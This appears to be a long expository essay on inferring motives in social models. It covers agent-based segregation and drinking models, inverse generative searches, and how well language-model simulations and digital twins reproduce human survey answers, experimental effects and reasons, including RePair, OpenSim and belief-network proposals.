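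Denmark's tax on new cars had hardly changed, so Gillingham and colleagues used estimated preferences to predict how people would respond to a change. They also modelled the used-car market, because a tax on new cars affects what people will pay for old ones. Rawat and Rust compare this kind of calculation to crash-testing a policy on a computer before trying it on the public. They explain that if Denmark had changed the tax often, a purely statistical model could have predicted the response from past records, without anyone needing to know the motive.

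Friedman could correctly answer that his own standard would reject a model whose predictions failed after the tax cut, but a government wants to know which model is wrong before it cuts the tax. Lucas's argument doesn't guarantee that a model with motives will do better. Researchers can infer preferences from choices only by making further assumptions, and a model with the wrong motives may predict worse than a simple rule of thumb.

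Researchers can therefore leave motives out when they forecast behaviour under the conditions that produced their data, or under changes that the data cover. A council can rely on recent trends to forecast how many school places East will need next year. Motives also matter little if all the plausible ones would lead to the same response to a policy. And a model like Schelling's can show that a mild preference is enough to cause segregation, even if nobody in a particular city has that preference.

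Motives are much harder to leave out of a model when a policy is new. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) make a similar distinction in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, where they compare a purely predictive model to a barometer. Its reading helps to forecast the weather, but moving the needle won't stop the rain. In Epstein's example from the covid pandemic, epidemiologists could estimate how many people needed to be vaccinated without knowing why anyone refused, but officials who wanted to persuade the people refusing had to understand their fears.

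Researchers also need to know what people want in order to judge whether a policy makes them better off. Even a perfect forecast of Danish car sales wouldn't show how much the cars are worth to the people who buy them.

### Matching several patterns at once

Modellers can narrow down the possible rules by requiring a model to match several patterns instead of one. Few rules will match them all, even if each pattern is easy to match by itself. The ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues described this method in 2005 and called it pattern-oriented modelling. Modellers choose patterns at different levels, such as how individuals move and how the whole population is distributed. They then try rival rules in the same model and discard any that don't reproduce every pattern.

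Steven Railsback and Bret Harvey used this approach to study how trout choose where to feed. They tested their simulated trout against six patterns, including how trout respond to floods, predators and larger trout. Trout that chose places only to grow quickly, or only to survive the day, failed to reproduce some of the patterns. Trout that weighed food against danger over a longer period reproduced all six.

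In the imaginary town, a researcher could compare green households with different incomes. If income explains the map, every green household that can afford East should live there. If landlords are turning green households away, many that can afford East will live in West. Records of applications would help too, because landlords can only turn down people who apply, while green households that prefer West would seldom apply to East.

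But some motives would pass all of these tests. Green households might avoid East because they enjoy living among other green households, or because they expect blue neighbours to be hostile. Either way, households with good incomes would stay in West and not apply. Checking more patterns helps only if the rival motives predict different ones, so the researcher would have to find out what these households expect, or see whether they apply once they have good reason to feel safe.

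### Searching for rules automatically

Modellers usually test a few rules they have thought of, so they can easily miss others that fit. Epstein proposes having a computer search for rules instead, an approach he calls inverse generative social science. The researcher chooses a target pattern and a list of ingredients, such as the race of the neighbours or the distance of a move. The computer combines these into formulas, runs a simulation with each one and scores how close the result is to the target. It keeps the best formulas, changes them slightly or swaps parts between them, and tests the new ones.

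In *Generating Mixed Patterns of Residential Segregation*, Gunaratne, Hatna and colleagues (2023) looked for rules that produce a mix of segregated and integrated areas, as many real cities have. Epstein lists the ten best rules, scored out of a maximum of 0.333. The best rule scored 0.305 and the second 0.226. The next two used different formulas built from the same four factors and scored 0.180 and 0.178. A rule based on race alone, like Schelling's, scored only 0.061.

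In the winning rule, the value of a neighbourhood is minus the household's tendency to move, divided by the share of neighbours of its own race. Households still prefer neighbours like themselves, but their history of moving also matters. The large differences between the scores are a reason to prefer this rule to the other nine. However, the search could only find formulas made from the ingredients supplied, and it gave every household in a simulation the same formula.

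People who care only about race can also produce a map with mixed and segregated areas side by side if they differ in how tolerant they are. *Combining Segregation and Integration* reports this result from a version of Schelling's model in which people require different shares of similar neighbours. Both kinds of area appeared when a substantial proportion of people required less than a fifth, or more than two thirds. Such a map therefore doesn't show whether habits of moving matter or people just differ in tolerance.

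Even a small difference between formulas can matter for policy. Vu, Probst and colleagues, in *Toward inverse generative social science using multi-objective genetic programming*, started from an existing model of drinking in the United States, which uses this formula:

inclination to drink = *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × √(*i* × *d*)

Here *a* is how little a person cares about social norms, *p* is how much they enjoy drinking, *i* is how acceptable they think drinking is and *d* is how common they think it is. All four range from 0 to 1. The modellers weren't sure whether to combine *i* and *d* using the square root of their product or an ordinary average, so they let the search use either.

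For someone whose *a* is 0.5, *p* is 0.6, *i* is 0.4 and *d* is 0.9, the original formula gives an inclination to drink of 0.60, and the version with an ordinary average gives 0.625. Survey data would hardly distinguish the two. But if a campaign makes drinking seem much less acceptable, so that *i* falls to 0.1, the original formula gives 0.45, a drop of 0.15, while the other gives 0.55, a drop half as large.

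Vu and colleagues scored each formula on how well it fitted and how easy it was to interpret, and found that these goals conflict. In a related search that Epstein describes, the best-fitting of eight rules for drinking had three nested square roots, while the simplest, which used only enjoyment, fitted worst. It is hard to believe that anyone reasons with nested square roots, but Friedman would have judged the rule by its predictions.

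The search may also have favoured the original theory. The full model has 27 numerical settings, and retuning them for every new formula would have taken too long. Vu and colleagues therefore chose the best of 5,000 combinations of settings for the original formula and used the same settings for all the rivals, retuning them only for the most promising rivals at the end. They acknowledge that the search probably missed some good formulas as a result.

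### Motives written as sentences

In some newer agent-based models, a large language model chooses each agent's actions from a description of the agent and its situation. A researcher can write that a family wants to live among people like itself instead of expressing that motive as a formula. But the researcher can't be sure how the model will interpret the sentence, or whether a familiar pattern comes from the stated motive or from something the model learned in training. Zhao and colleagues found that early studies often relied on whether the agents seemed believable, which is weak evidence about how a collective pattern arises.

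Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues think such agents are most useful in games and training exercises, where a plausible character may be enough (*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, 2026). They also accept using them to explore hypotheses, provided the results hold up when the wording or the language model changes. They consider precise forecasts, such as election results, currently unsupported. Friedman's argument therefore does little to support these simulations unless someone has checked their forecasts against what happened.

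In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) introduced RePair, a method for testing motives inside such a simulation. They write a candidate motive as one sentence, predict its effect and add the sentence to every agent's description. They then compare the result with a baseline that uses the same language model, background text and starting conditions but leaves out the sentence. They repeat this with several models and wordings to estimate an average effect and a range of uncertainty.

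The researchers tested 23 motives in four simulated worlds, which covered segregation, contributions to a shared fund, group discussion and the spread of cooperation. For 12 of the 23, the 90 per cent interval for the effect lay entirely in the predicted direction. If none of the sentences had an effect, only about one would be expected to pass this test by chance. Many of the sentences therefore influenced the outcome, but that alone doesn't show that they did so in the way the researchers proposed.

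The segregation world was a block of 32 homes in mid-century America, where 30 per cent of households were black at the start. Every six months for ten years, each household chose one action from a list that included moving away and talking to neighbours. Liu and colleagues measured how much more often white households left than black households did. The table shows the five motives with clear effects.

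| Motive added to every household | White households leaving per half-year | Black households leaving per half-year | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 5.8% | 3.4% | 2.4 |
| Dislike of being in the minority | 11.2% | 5.2% | 6.0 |
| Prejudice against the other group | 12.7% | 5.9% | 6.8 |
| Attraction to one's own group | 8.7% | 3.8% | 4.9 |
| Expectation that similar neighbours will leave | 10.4% | 5.9% | 4.5 |
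| Wish for children to grow up among different people | 3.8% | 3.1% | 0.7 |

Attraction to one's own group and the expectation that others will leave produced similar gaps, so the gap would be a poor way to tell these motives apart. They differ in the records of individual households. Under attraction, black households left only slightly more often than in the baseline. Under the expectation that others will leave, they left much more often, and the average departure came in the seventh half-year instead of around the eleventh.

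These records also showed when a motive had failed to produce the behaviour through which it was supposed to work. One sentence said that getting to know new neighbours improved the household's opinion of them. It was based on the theory that contact between groups reduces prejudice, but households given this sentence directed only 34 per cent of their actions towards neighbours, compared with 43 per cent in the baseline. The sentence had no clear effect on the gap, but this is a weak test of the theory because the extra contact never took place.

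An effect can also appear too early for the proposed explanation. In the world about the spread of cooperation, 16 agents sat at four tables and decided how much of 20 credits to contribute to a shared fund. After each round they saw what the others at their table had given, then moved to a new table. The sentence "You tend to do what the people around you were doing" raised the average contribution by 1.76 credits over five rounds. The increase was already present in the first round, when agents gave 7.3 credits, compared with 5.7 in the baseline. Copying can't explain that first-round increase, because the agents had not yet seen any contributions.

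The sentence therefore seems to have made agents more generous before they had anyone to copy. Two other motives with clear effects in this world, one about social norms and one about slacking in groups, also changed contributions in the first round. Copying could still have affected later rounds. Liu and colleagues suggest testing this by varying whether agents can see what others gave.

In the simulation of contributions to a shared fund, agents could pay to punish one another. When Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter ran a similar experiment with people, contributions stayed high if punishment was possible. A common explanation is that people will pay to punish those who contribute too little. When Liu and colleagues gave agents a sentence expressing this willingness, the number of punishments per game rose by 15.6 from a baseline of 6.7. Agents contributed slightly less often, but the average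 amount rose by 1.45 credits, so whether the motive increased cooperation depends on whether researchers measure how often agents contribute or how much.

This world's baseline also differed from the human experiment. Agents contributed less often as the game went on, and those who had just been punished contributed no more often in the next round than those who hadn't been. More than half of the punishments went to agents who were giving at least their table's average. The simulation may therefore lack the process that made punishment work among people.

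Some effects depended on how the researchers worded or placed a motive. They wrote 26 versions of a sentence about disliking unequal outcomes, and half of them changed how often agents contributed in the opposite direction from the prediction. They also told agents to give about as much as they expected others to give. Moving this instruction from the end of the description to near the beginning removed about two thirds of its effect. A person's motive wouldn't change because someone mentioned it earlier in a description, so these differences come from how language models respond to text.

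The number of actions households could take also affected whether they decided to move. When households in the segregation world could take as many actions as they liked, they spent their time on conversation and routine, and decided to move in only one of six trial runs. When each household had to choose a single action, some decided to move in all six. Liu and colleagues settled on this rule before testing any motives, so they didn't choose it to favour a particular motive, but the rates at which households left still depend partly on it.

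These results concern only the simulated worlds, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that prejudice or the expectation of flight drove real families out of American neighbourhoods. The simulation could still help a historian decide what to look for. If many families left because they expected others to go, real records might show early departures among both white and black households, which a preference for one's own group would not predict as strongly.

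## What a behavioural match shows about people simulated by language models

Liu and colleagues wrote motives into their agents' descriptions and measured the effect of each one. Most researchers who simulate people with language models describe a person without specifying a motive, ask the model what that person would say or do, and compare the output with what real people said or did.

### Standing in for a person

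In the simplest simulations, a researcher gives the model a short profile, such as a person's age, gender and education, and asks how this person would answer a survey question or respond in an experiment. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these simulations from digital twins, which simulate particular individuals. To build a twin, the researcher also gives the model the individual's earlier survey answers or an interview transcript. Other researchers let many simulated people exchange messages with each other.

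A simulation can do well on one measure of fit and badly on another:

- To score individual answers, researchers compare each person with their own twin. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by a sixth of the range, so its accuracy is 0.83.
- To score group distributions, they compare the share of people who give each answer. If 60 per cent of people agree with a statement and 55 per cent of simulated people do, the total variation distance is 0.05, because 5 in every 100 simulated people would have to change their answer.
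- To score experimental effects, they simulate each condition of an experiment and check whether the difference has the right direction and size.
- To score believability, they ask judges whether the output seems human.

Individual answers are hard to score because people don't always give the same answer twice. *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (2026) points out that a recorded answer is only one draw from the answers a person might have given. Suppose someone would agree with a statement on seven days out of ten. A model that reproduces that rate exactly would match a single recorded answer only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of the time. A model that always agrees would represent the person less faithfully but match 70 per cent of the time.

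Joon Sung Park and colleagues allowed for inconsistency in people's own answers in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave a language model the transcripts, and had it answer the General Social Survey as each person would. The participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart. The model predicted their answers 85 per cent as accurately as they repeated them.

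*Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the model's 85 per cent score is relative to how often participants repeated their own answers, so it isn't the share of answers the model got right. If participants repeated 80 per cent of their answers, for example, the model would have matched 0.85 × 80 = 68 per cent. On the same adjusted scale, models given only demographic facts scored about 70 per cent, so the interviews added roughly 15 points.

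Other researchers can't easily check how much the interviews revealed about the survey answers, because the data aren't public. For example, someone who mentions in an interview that they never go to church has already answered a survey question about attendance. The score also compares only answers, so a person and their twin match if both report little confidence in the government, even if the model never represented the person's reason.

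### Predicting surveys and experiments

The best evidence that language models can predict people's behaviour comes from experiments. *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026) covers 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate participants in each condition and took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect. These predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar et al.), covered 476 effects and reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation remained high for experiments that were still unpublished when the model's training data ended, so the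 model could not simply have repeated their results.

However, the predicted effects were consistently too large, which a correlation doesn't measure. If three messages change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a simulation predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect. A campaign could use this simulation to choose the best message, but not to decide whether any of them was worth the cost.

Simulations can also produce effects that people don't show. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Cui and colleagues, who simulated 156 experiments from psychology and management. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but they also gave significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant among people. If one model reached both figures, it would find an effect about as often whether or not the human experiment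 had, so researchers could learn almost nothing from its significant results.

Survey simulations have become quite accurate for groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a system that gets the direction of differences between groups right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 76.8 per cent for a statistical model based on demographics. On questions held out from training, the system's total variation distance from the real answers was 0.045. Using the national figures for every group gave a distance of 0.056, so most of the closeness came from knowing national opinion.

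Further training on human data can also help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. In completely new studies, their best model's predictions were 36 per cent closer to the distribution of human answers.

These results justify using simulations to decide what to study next. A researcher could simulate ten versions of an experiment and run the most promising one with people. If the simulation is wrong, the researcher will have wasted one experiment but will discover the error from its results.

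### What digital twins get wrong

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested digital twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions. In 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, they asked people and their twins the same questions and compared the twins with simpler alternatives.

| Source of the simulated answers | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
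|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers score 0.629, so an accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive than it looks. Adding the 500 answers barely improved on the accuracy achieved with 14 demographic facts. The correlation is a better test of whether twins capture differences between people. It rose with more information, but 0.197 is still weak.

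Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues calculated it across people for each question. Suppose nearly everyone wants clean water and hardly anyone wants a new tax. A model that predicts the average answers for everyone will do well across questions, even though it can't tell who wants the tax. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found this contrast within a single dataset, where correlations across questions were medium to large but most correlations across people were below 0.30.

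A simulation can reproduce an experimental effect and still be almost useless for predicting individuals' answers. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, compared people with their digital twins in 12 experiments. One tested framing, in which people choose differently when the same options appear as gains or as losses. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations among people and a fairly close 0.94 among twins. But within each condition, the correlation between people and their own twins was 0.003. Shuffling the twins' answers among the people in each condition would have left the effect unchanged and made the individual predictions hardly any worse.

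Researchers can correct a simulation's average error by also questioning some real people. Suppose a model predicts that 60 per cent of a large population would stay silent. If it also predicts 60 per cent for a random sample in which 70 per cent really are silent, the researchers add 10 points to the population estimate. Hullman and colleagues call this statistical calibration. If its assumptions hold, it can give unbiased estimates, unlike the uncorrected simulation. But it doesn't greatly reduce the number of people researchers need to question when twins' answers correlate only weakly with those of the people they simulate. For an average, the largest possible reduction in variance is the square of that correlation. When the correlation is 0.2, the reduction is at most 4 per cent, so a study that needed 1,000 people would still need 960, even with unlimited twins.

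Twins can also be more rational than the people they represent. Zhang and Ma used a vaccination scenario that tests whether people would rather risk harm by doing nothing than by acting. About 45 per cent of people typically refuse the vaccine in this scenario, but only 0.2 to 9.4 per cent of twins did, depending on the model. Health planners who relied on these twins would expect very few refusals. One model reproduced 5 of 16 effects found among people and another reproduced 11, so better models may remove some of these failures.

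### Judging by believability

Simulations of interacting agents have often had much weaker tests. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 papers. In 22 of them, the main validation was purely subjective, and 15 used no other kind. For subjective validation, the researchers, paid judges or another language model decided whether the output seemed human, or the researchers argued that it resembled a familiar social pattern.

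A believable conversation is weak evidence because people are bad at recognising text written by a machine. In closer comparisons, the models' messages were longer, more polite and more articulate than people's. The review covers papers found by March 2025, when the field was young, so practice may have improved since.

Quantitative tests can also measure the wrong thing. Larooij and Törnberg say that a simulation should be accurate in the respects that matter for its purpose. Researchers who want to know whether a smaller audience would lead teenagers to post more need to check how the simulated teenagers' posting changes with audience size. Yet researchers who simulate social media often check whether the posts are worded like real ones, which has little bearing on that question.

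### Three processes behind one result

The position paper *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* (2026) names three processes that can lead to the same simulated outcome. Suppose simulated employees discuss a plan, and those who disagree with the majority gradually stop speaking.

- The model may be retrieving a pattern from its training data. Many texts describe the spiral of silence, and the discussion may resemble them closely enough for the model to continue in the same way.
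- The agents may be complying with the prompt. If their descriptions call them cautious junior employees, they may go quiet because cautious junior employees are supposed to.
- The agents may be influencing one another. Each reads the others' messages, finds little support and says less.

The three can also combine in different proportions, and the number of agents who fall silent doesn't show which combination was at work. To tell the combinations apart, researchers would have to record something else or change the simulation. For instance, they could stop the agents from seeing one another's messages. If just as many fell silent, influence between agents could not be the main explanation. If fewer did, influence would be more likely, but the model might still be following the theory, which also says that people need to hear the majority before they fall silent.

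Ashery and colleagues had pairs of language-model agents repeatedly choose a word, rewarding them if they chose the same one, and found that whole populations settled on a shared word without central coordination. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models might be reproducing what they had learned about such games. They showed 14 models the rules and asked whether the rules resembled anything in social science. Most identified a coordination game and gave the best move after a success, and many predicted that the population would converge.

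This shows that the knowledge was available, but not that the models used it while playing. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the original researchers argue that contaminated training data doesn't rule out real collective dynamics. They point out that their populations also developed collective biases, in which a group came to favour one word even when its members individually did not. This answers the simplest version of the objection well, because the knowledge that players will agree doesn't include which word they will agree on. But it doesn't show that human groups develop the same biases for the same reasons.

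Agents that each match a person's behaviour may still interact differently from those people. *Bias Cascade* (2026) proves that agents can match how often each person takes each action, at every moment and under every intervention, without matching how the people's actions depend on one another. Suppose two colleagues each speak at half of all meetings, and a complaint succeeds if both speak and fails otherwise. It succeeds at a quarter of meetings if they decide independently, but at half if each speaks only when the other does. A simulation could therefore reproduce exactly how often each colleague speaks and be wrong by a factor of two about how often the complaint succeeds.

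Simulated agents also have nothing at stake. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that language models can simulate how a convention spreads, but not bargaining, punishment or other situations in which people could gain by acting against the group. That claim seems too strong if the aim is only to predict behaviour, since a spectator can guess when a poker player will fold without betting any money. The lack of stakes is a better reason not to treat an agent that stays silent as a model of a frightened employee, because the agent has no job to lose.

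### Prediction and replacement

The position paper accepts that GPT-4 simulations predict many experimental effects well, including some from after the model's training. It argues that they still cannot replace human subjects, because matching people's past responses is not enough. Researchers also need reason to believe that the simulation captures the process that produces people's behaviour. The paper would allow researchers to use simulations to suggest hypotheses and make forecasts, but would count them as evidence about people only if researchers stated and tested the assumptions linking the simulation to human behaviour.

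A simulated experiment on employees gives the right answer only if the model responds to a promise of protection from reprisals as the employees would. A randomised experiment on real employees doesn't have to meet this condition, because it can show that the promise works even if nobody knows why.

The predictive record seriously challenges this argument. An experimental effect is a response to a change in conditions, so a model that predicts hundreds of them has done more than match behaviour under unchanged conditions. Friedman, who judged models by their predictions, might ask for nothing further. The record supports forecasts of similar experiments, such as the effect of a new message in an American survey, but it gives much less support to forecasts about employees who could lose their jobs, because answering a survey carries no such risk. Researchers who want to forecast what those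 employees would do need some other reason to think that the model and the employees would respond alike.

### Fearful silence in the wrong group

Suppose a company has 100 temporary and 100 permanent employees, and 30 of each speak at meetings. Some of the silent employees are afraid to speak, and the rest have nothing to say. A simulation can match how often each group is silent and still attribute the fear to the wrong group.

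| Group | Speak | Silent and afraid | Silent with nothing to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary staff, real | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Temporary staff, simulated | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Permanent staff, real | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Permanent staff, simulated | 30 | 40 | 30 |

The simulation gets the rate of silence right, both overall, at 70 per cent, and within each group. It could even be right about which individuals speak. It would also match a survey that estimated how many employees were frightened without dividing them by contract, since the total is 50 in both cases.

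Suppose the company can protect only one group from reprisals, and that everyone who is afraid would speak if protected. The simulation predicts 40 new speakers if the company protects its permanent staff and 10 if it protects its temporary staff, so the company protects the permanent staff and gains 10 speakers instead of 40.

A model might make this mistake if its training data contained many accounts of long-serving employees who feared for their pensions and few of temporary workers who feared losing their next contract. Peng and colleagues found that twins rely on stereotypes, although they measured this in the twins' answers, not in reasons for silence. The company could discover the error by asking employees in confidence why they were silent, or by first protecting a few people in each group and seeing whether they spoke up.

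### The same rate for new reasons

A simulation that was right about people's reasons can also become wrong about them while still matching their behaviour perfectly. Suppose a second simulation gets the reasons of all 100 temporary employees right. Then a new manager arrives who never punishes anyone but ignores every suggestion. Over the next year, 30 of the 40 frightened employees lose their fear but stay silent because they conclude that speaking is pointless.

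The rate is still 70 per cent, so someone who checked the simulation against attendance records and minutes every month would see no reason to revise it. But the simulation would now predict that promising protection would get 40 more people to speak, when only 10 are still afraid. It would also predict that no more people would speak if the manager began to act on suggestions, although that might persuade the other 30.

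Updating the simulation with news of the manager might help, but models don't always make good use of such information. Zhang and Ma compared twins with people surveyed during the covid pandemic, and varied what they told the models about the date and current events. One model's accuracy stayed between 0.765 and 0.770 whatever it was told. The study measured the accuracy of answers, so it is only indirect evidence about reasons.

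### Two histories of a silent account

On social media, researchers usually see people only when they post, reply or share. But many simulations give each account an opinion or emotion and update it at every step, even when the real person did nothing. *Rethinking Social Simulation in Open-Population Systems* (Zhang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how well any simulator can recover hidden changes in opinion or emotion from the platform's records.

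Suppose an account posts sincere support for a policy on Monday and Wednesday and is inactive on Tuesday. The owner may have supported the policy on all three days, or may have had enough doubts to oppose it on Tuesday and then overcome them by Wednesday. Both histories would produce the same two posts.

A simulator has to estimate the probability that the owner's view changed between Monday and Tuesday. The true value is 0 under the first history and 1 under the second. Both histories leave the same record, so the simulator must give the same estimate for both. An estimate of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 under each history, and any other estimate has a larger error under one of them, so the worst-case squared error is at least 0.25.

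The general result covers histories that leave similar but not identical records:

worst-case squared error ≥ (Δ² / 4) × (1 − *TV*)

Δ is the difference between the two true values. *TV* is the total variation distance between the distributions of records that the two histories produce. It is 0 if they produce the same records equally often and 1 if they never produce the same record. If the records are identical, the two squared errors add up to at least Δ²/2 whatever estimate the simulator gives, so the larger one is at least Δ²/4.

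In the example, Δ is 1 and *TV* is 0, so the bound is a quarter. If half of the people who had doubts posted about them on Tuesday, *TV* would be 0.5 and the bound would fall to an eighth. More revealing records can therefore lower the bound, but a larger model can't. Zhang and colleagues write, "Increasing simulator capacity cannot resolve a distinction absent from the observations."

The same calculation applies to reasons for silence, if 1 means the owner wanted to post on Tuesday but was too afraid, and 0 means the owner had nothing to say.

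The bound describes the worst case, and a simulator with outside information can do better on average. If interviews showed that a tenth of such users had doubts, a simulator that answered 0.1 for everyone would have an average squared error of 0.09. A large model might estimate a similar figure from its training data. But the platform's records couldn't show whether a figure from either source was right for these users. The figure also wouldn't identify which of them had doubts.

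### Simulating communication

Zhang and colleagues respond by changing what they simulate. Their program, OpenSim, predicts who communicates and what they say, and doesn't keep track of anyone's private opinions between posts. At each step, it works as follows:

1. It forecasts the number of posts, replies and shares from the discussion so far and from outside events, which the researchers supply.
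2. It selects that many accounts from a pool, using their profiles and past activity.
3. It predicts the mix of attitudes that these accounts will express.
4. A language model generates an action and a text for each selected account.
5. The program adds these to the history of the discussion and moves to the next step.

Predicting who takes part is an important addition. Some earlier simulators received the real list of participants at each step and had to predict only what those people would say. Zhang and colleagues prove that the total error in simulating a discussion is the sum of the error in who takes part and the error in what they say, so those earlier simulators were tested only on the second.

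They tested OpenSim on discussions from Chinese social media, using five small language models. Its predicted mix of attitudes was on average 35 per cent closer to the real one than that of MF-LLM, an earlier simulator that did receive the list. This gain is less clear-cut because OpenSim chose from accounts that had taken part in the same discussion, although it wasn't given the times of their posts. When it drew instead on 15,992 unrelated profiles, it did about as well as MF-LLM. That is still a good result without the list, and it suggests that forecasting a discussion's overall course doesn't require simulating the exact people involved.

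Zhang and colleagues also removed an influential outside message from each discussion, or replaced it with one taking the opposite side. The opposite messages shifted the simulated attitudes. But nobody observed how the real discussions would have gone without the original messages, so the experiment can't show whether those shifts were correct.

With this approach, researchers can check everything the simulator predicts against a record, including how many people post and what attitudes they express. They also don't have to claim that a language model resembles a human mind. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the simulated states as verified facts about real people's psychology. A platform could use such a simulator to forecast how a discussion will develop after an official statement, if it has records of similar discussions.

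The trade-off is that the researchers can't study people who don't post, or the private thoughts of those who do. If an account disappears from a discussion, OpenSim may correctly predict its absence, but it doesn't represent whether the owner lost interest, lost access or feared abuse. A platform deciding whether to spend money on moderation or on a cheaper mobile app would need to know the reason.

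## Checking simulated reasons against human reasons

OpenSim's designers avoided claims about private reasons by leaving those reasons out of the simulation. Kim and Boggust want researchers to keep the reasons and test them. A language model can write out its reasoning before it chooses an action, but most benchmarks for simulated people discard this reasoning trace and score only the action.

### Representational adequacy

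Kim and Boggust propose judging a simulation by triples of scenario, reasoning and action. Their main example is the teenager with two indiscreet friends. The scenario is a platform where peers, acquaintances and a few adults can see a post about a bad day, the reasoning is that the risk of exposure and judgement outweighs the wish to share, and the action is to delete the draft. An ordinary benchmark would check only whether the simulated teenager deletes the draft.

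A simulation is representationally adequate if its triples preserve the distinctions in human reasoning that a particular claim depends on. Adequacy therefore depends on the population, the scenario and the claim. The same simulation could be adequate for studying whether fear of indiscreet friends stops teenagers from sharing, but not for studying addiction to the platform.

Suppose that of 100 teenagers who don't post about a bad day, 50 fear being judged, 30 don't want to share and 20 think the platform is only for jokes. A simulation correctly identifies the 50 who are afraid, but attributes the silence of 10 others to lack of interest and of the remaining 40 to the belief that the platform is only for jokes. The simulation is adequate for the claim that half of these teenagers hold back out of fear, but not for the claim that few are put off by what other people post, because it doubles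 the number who think the platform is only for jokes.

Kim and Boggust would accept three kinds of evidence: members of the population recognise the reasoning, the reasoning fits what researchers have documented about the setting, and the mix of reasons matches the mix among real people. They want researchers to combine these because people misreport their own reasons, and a simulation that had to agree with the existing literature could never reveal anything new. They also want authors to say whether their claim is about behaviour or reasons, and to publish the triples so that the people concerned can dispute them. They think behavioural fit is enough for a simulation used only to predict behaviour.

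Kim and Boggust leave measurement as an open problem. Researchers still need a way to extract claims from a trace and verify them, and a way to proceed when teenagers and experts disagree or when nobody has studied the population before. Any measure also depends on what the trace is supposed to match, which the proposal leaves ambiguous. In one place it compares the trace with what people would say in the situation, and in another with the process behind their behaviour. If a frightened teenager would say she was busy, a trace that mentions being busy matches what she would say but misses the fear, which someone deciding whether to offer smaller audiences needs to know about.

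### Building beliefs into the simulation

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, would build each simulated person around an explicit map of beliefs, instead of letting a language model write whatever reasons sound plausible. Their proposed method has four steps:

1. A chatbot interviews a real person, asking why they hold a view and what they think affects what.
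2. A language model turns the answers into links, such as "transparency reduces worries about privacy".
3. The links form a network, in which each has a direction and a strength.
4. The researcher changes one belief and calculates how the change spreads to the others.

In the paper's example, an interviewee is inclined to oppose surveillance cameras. When the researcher sets transparency to high, the probability that this person worries about privacy falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and the probability of opposition falls from 0.7 to 0.2. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how an explicit network can reveal that one reason doesn't explain the whole change. If opposition depended on privacy alone, a fall of 0.4 in the probability of worry could reduce the probability of opposition by 0.4 at most. It falls by 0.5, so some of the change must come through something else, such as the interviewee's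 belief that transparency helps to reduce crime.

The reasons in such a network produce its conclusion, which isn't guaranteed for the reasons in a trace written by a language model. But researchers would still have to show that the interviewee reasons this way and didn't invent the links when the chatbot asked. Li and colleagues consider a related objection, that people often justify their views after the fact, so a model that does the same is realistic. They reply that human justifications still draw on memory, values and beliefs about causes. That is plausible for someone defending a long-held opinion, but less so for the participants who fluently explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

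In *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers built a benchmark to test how well ordinary language models follow a person's beliefs. For the benchmark, 54 people gave interviews and answered questionnaires about healthcare, surveillance and zoning. Models read part of a person's answers and predicted other beliefs, such as whether the person thought more reliable technology would increase support for surveillance cameras. They also predicted how the person's opinion would change if, for example, footage were kept for only two days.

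The best system predicted existing beliefs with 78 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for people who answered again two weeks later. For responses to a change, where near misses counted as correct, the best model reached 69 per cent and people reached 86 per cent. GPT-4o's main weakness was detecting when an opinion would change at all. On healthcare it got this right only 49 per cent of the time, although it usually got the direction of a change right. Longer interviews made almost no difference.

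Personal information helped GPT-4o predict how people would respond to a change. Its accuracy was 63 per cent with the right person's interview and 39 per cent with someone else's. But always giving the most common answer, which ignores individual differences, scored 58 per cent, only five points less than GPT-4o with the right interview. The human figures come from just 13 people, and the gap may have narrowed because the models date from 2025 or earlier. The models did worse at predicting responses to a change, which still matters because researchers mostly want to know people's reasons in order to predict those responses.

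### Reasons for buying sunscreen

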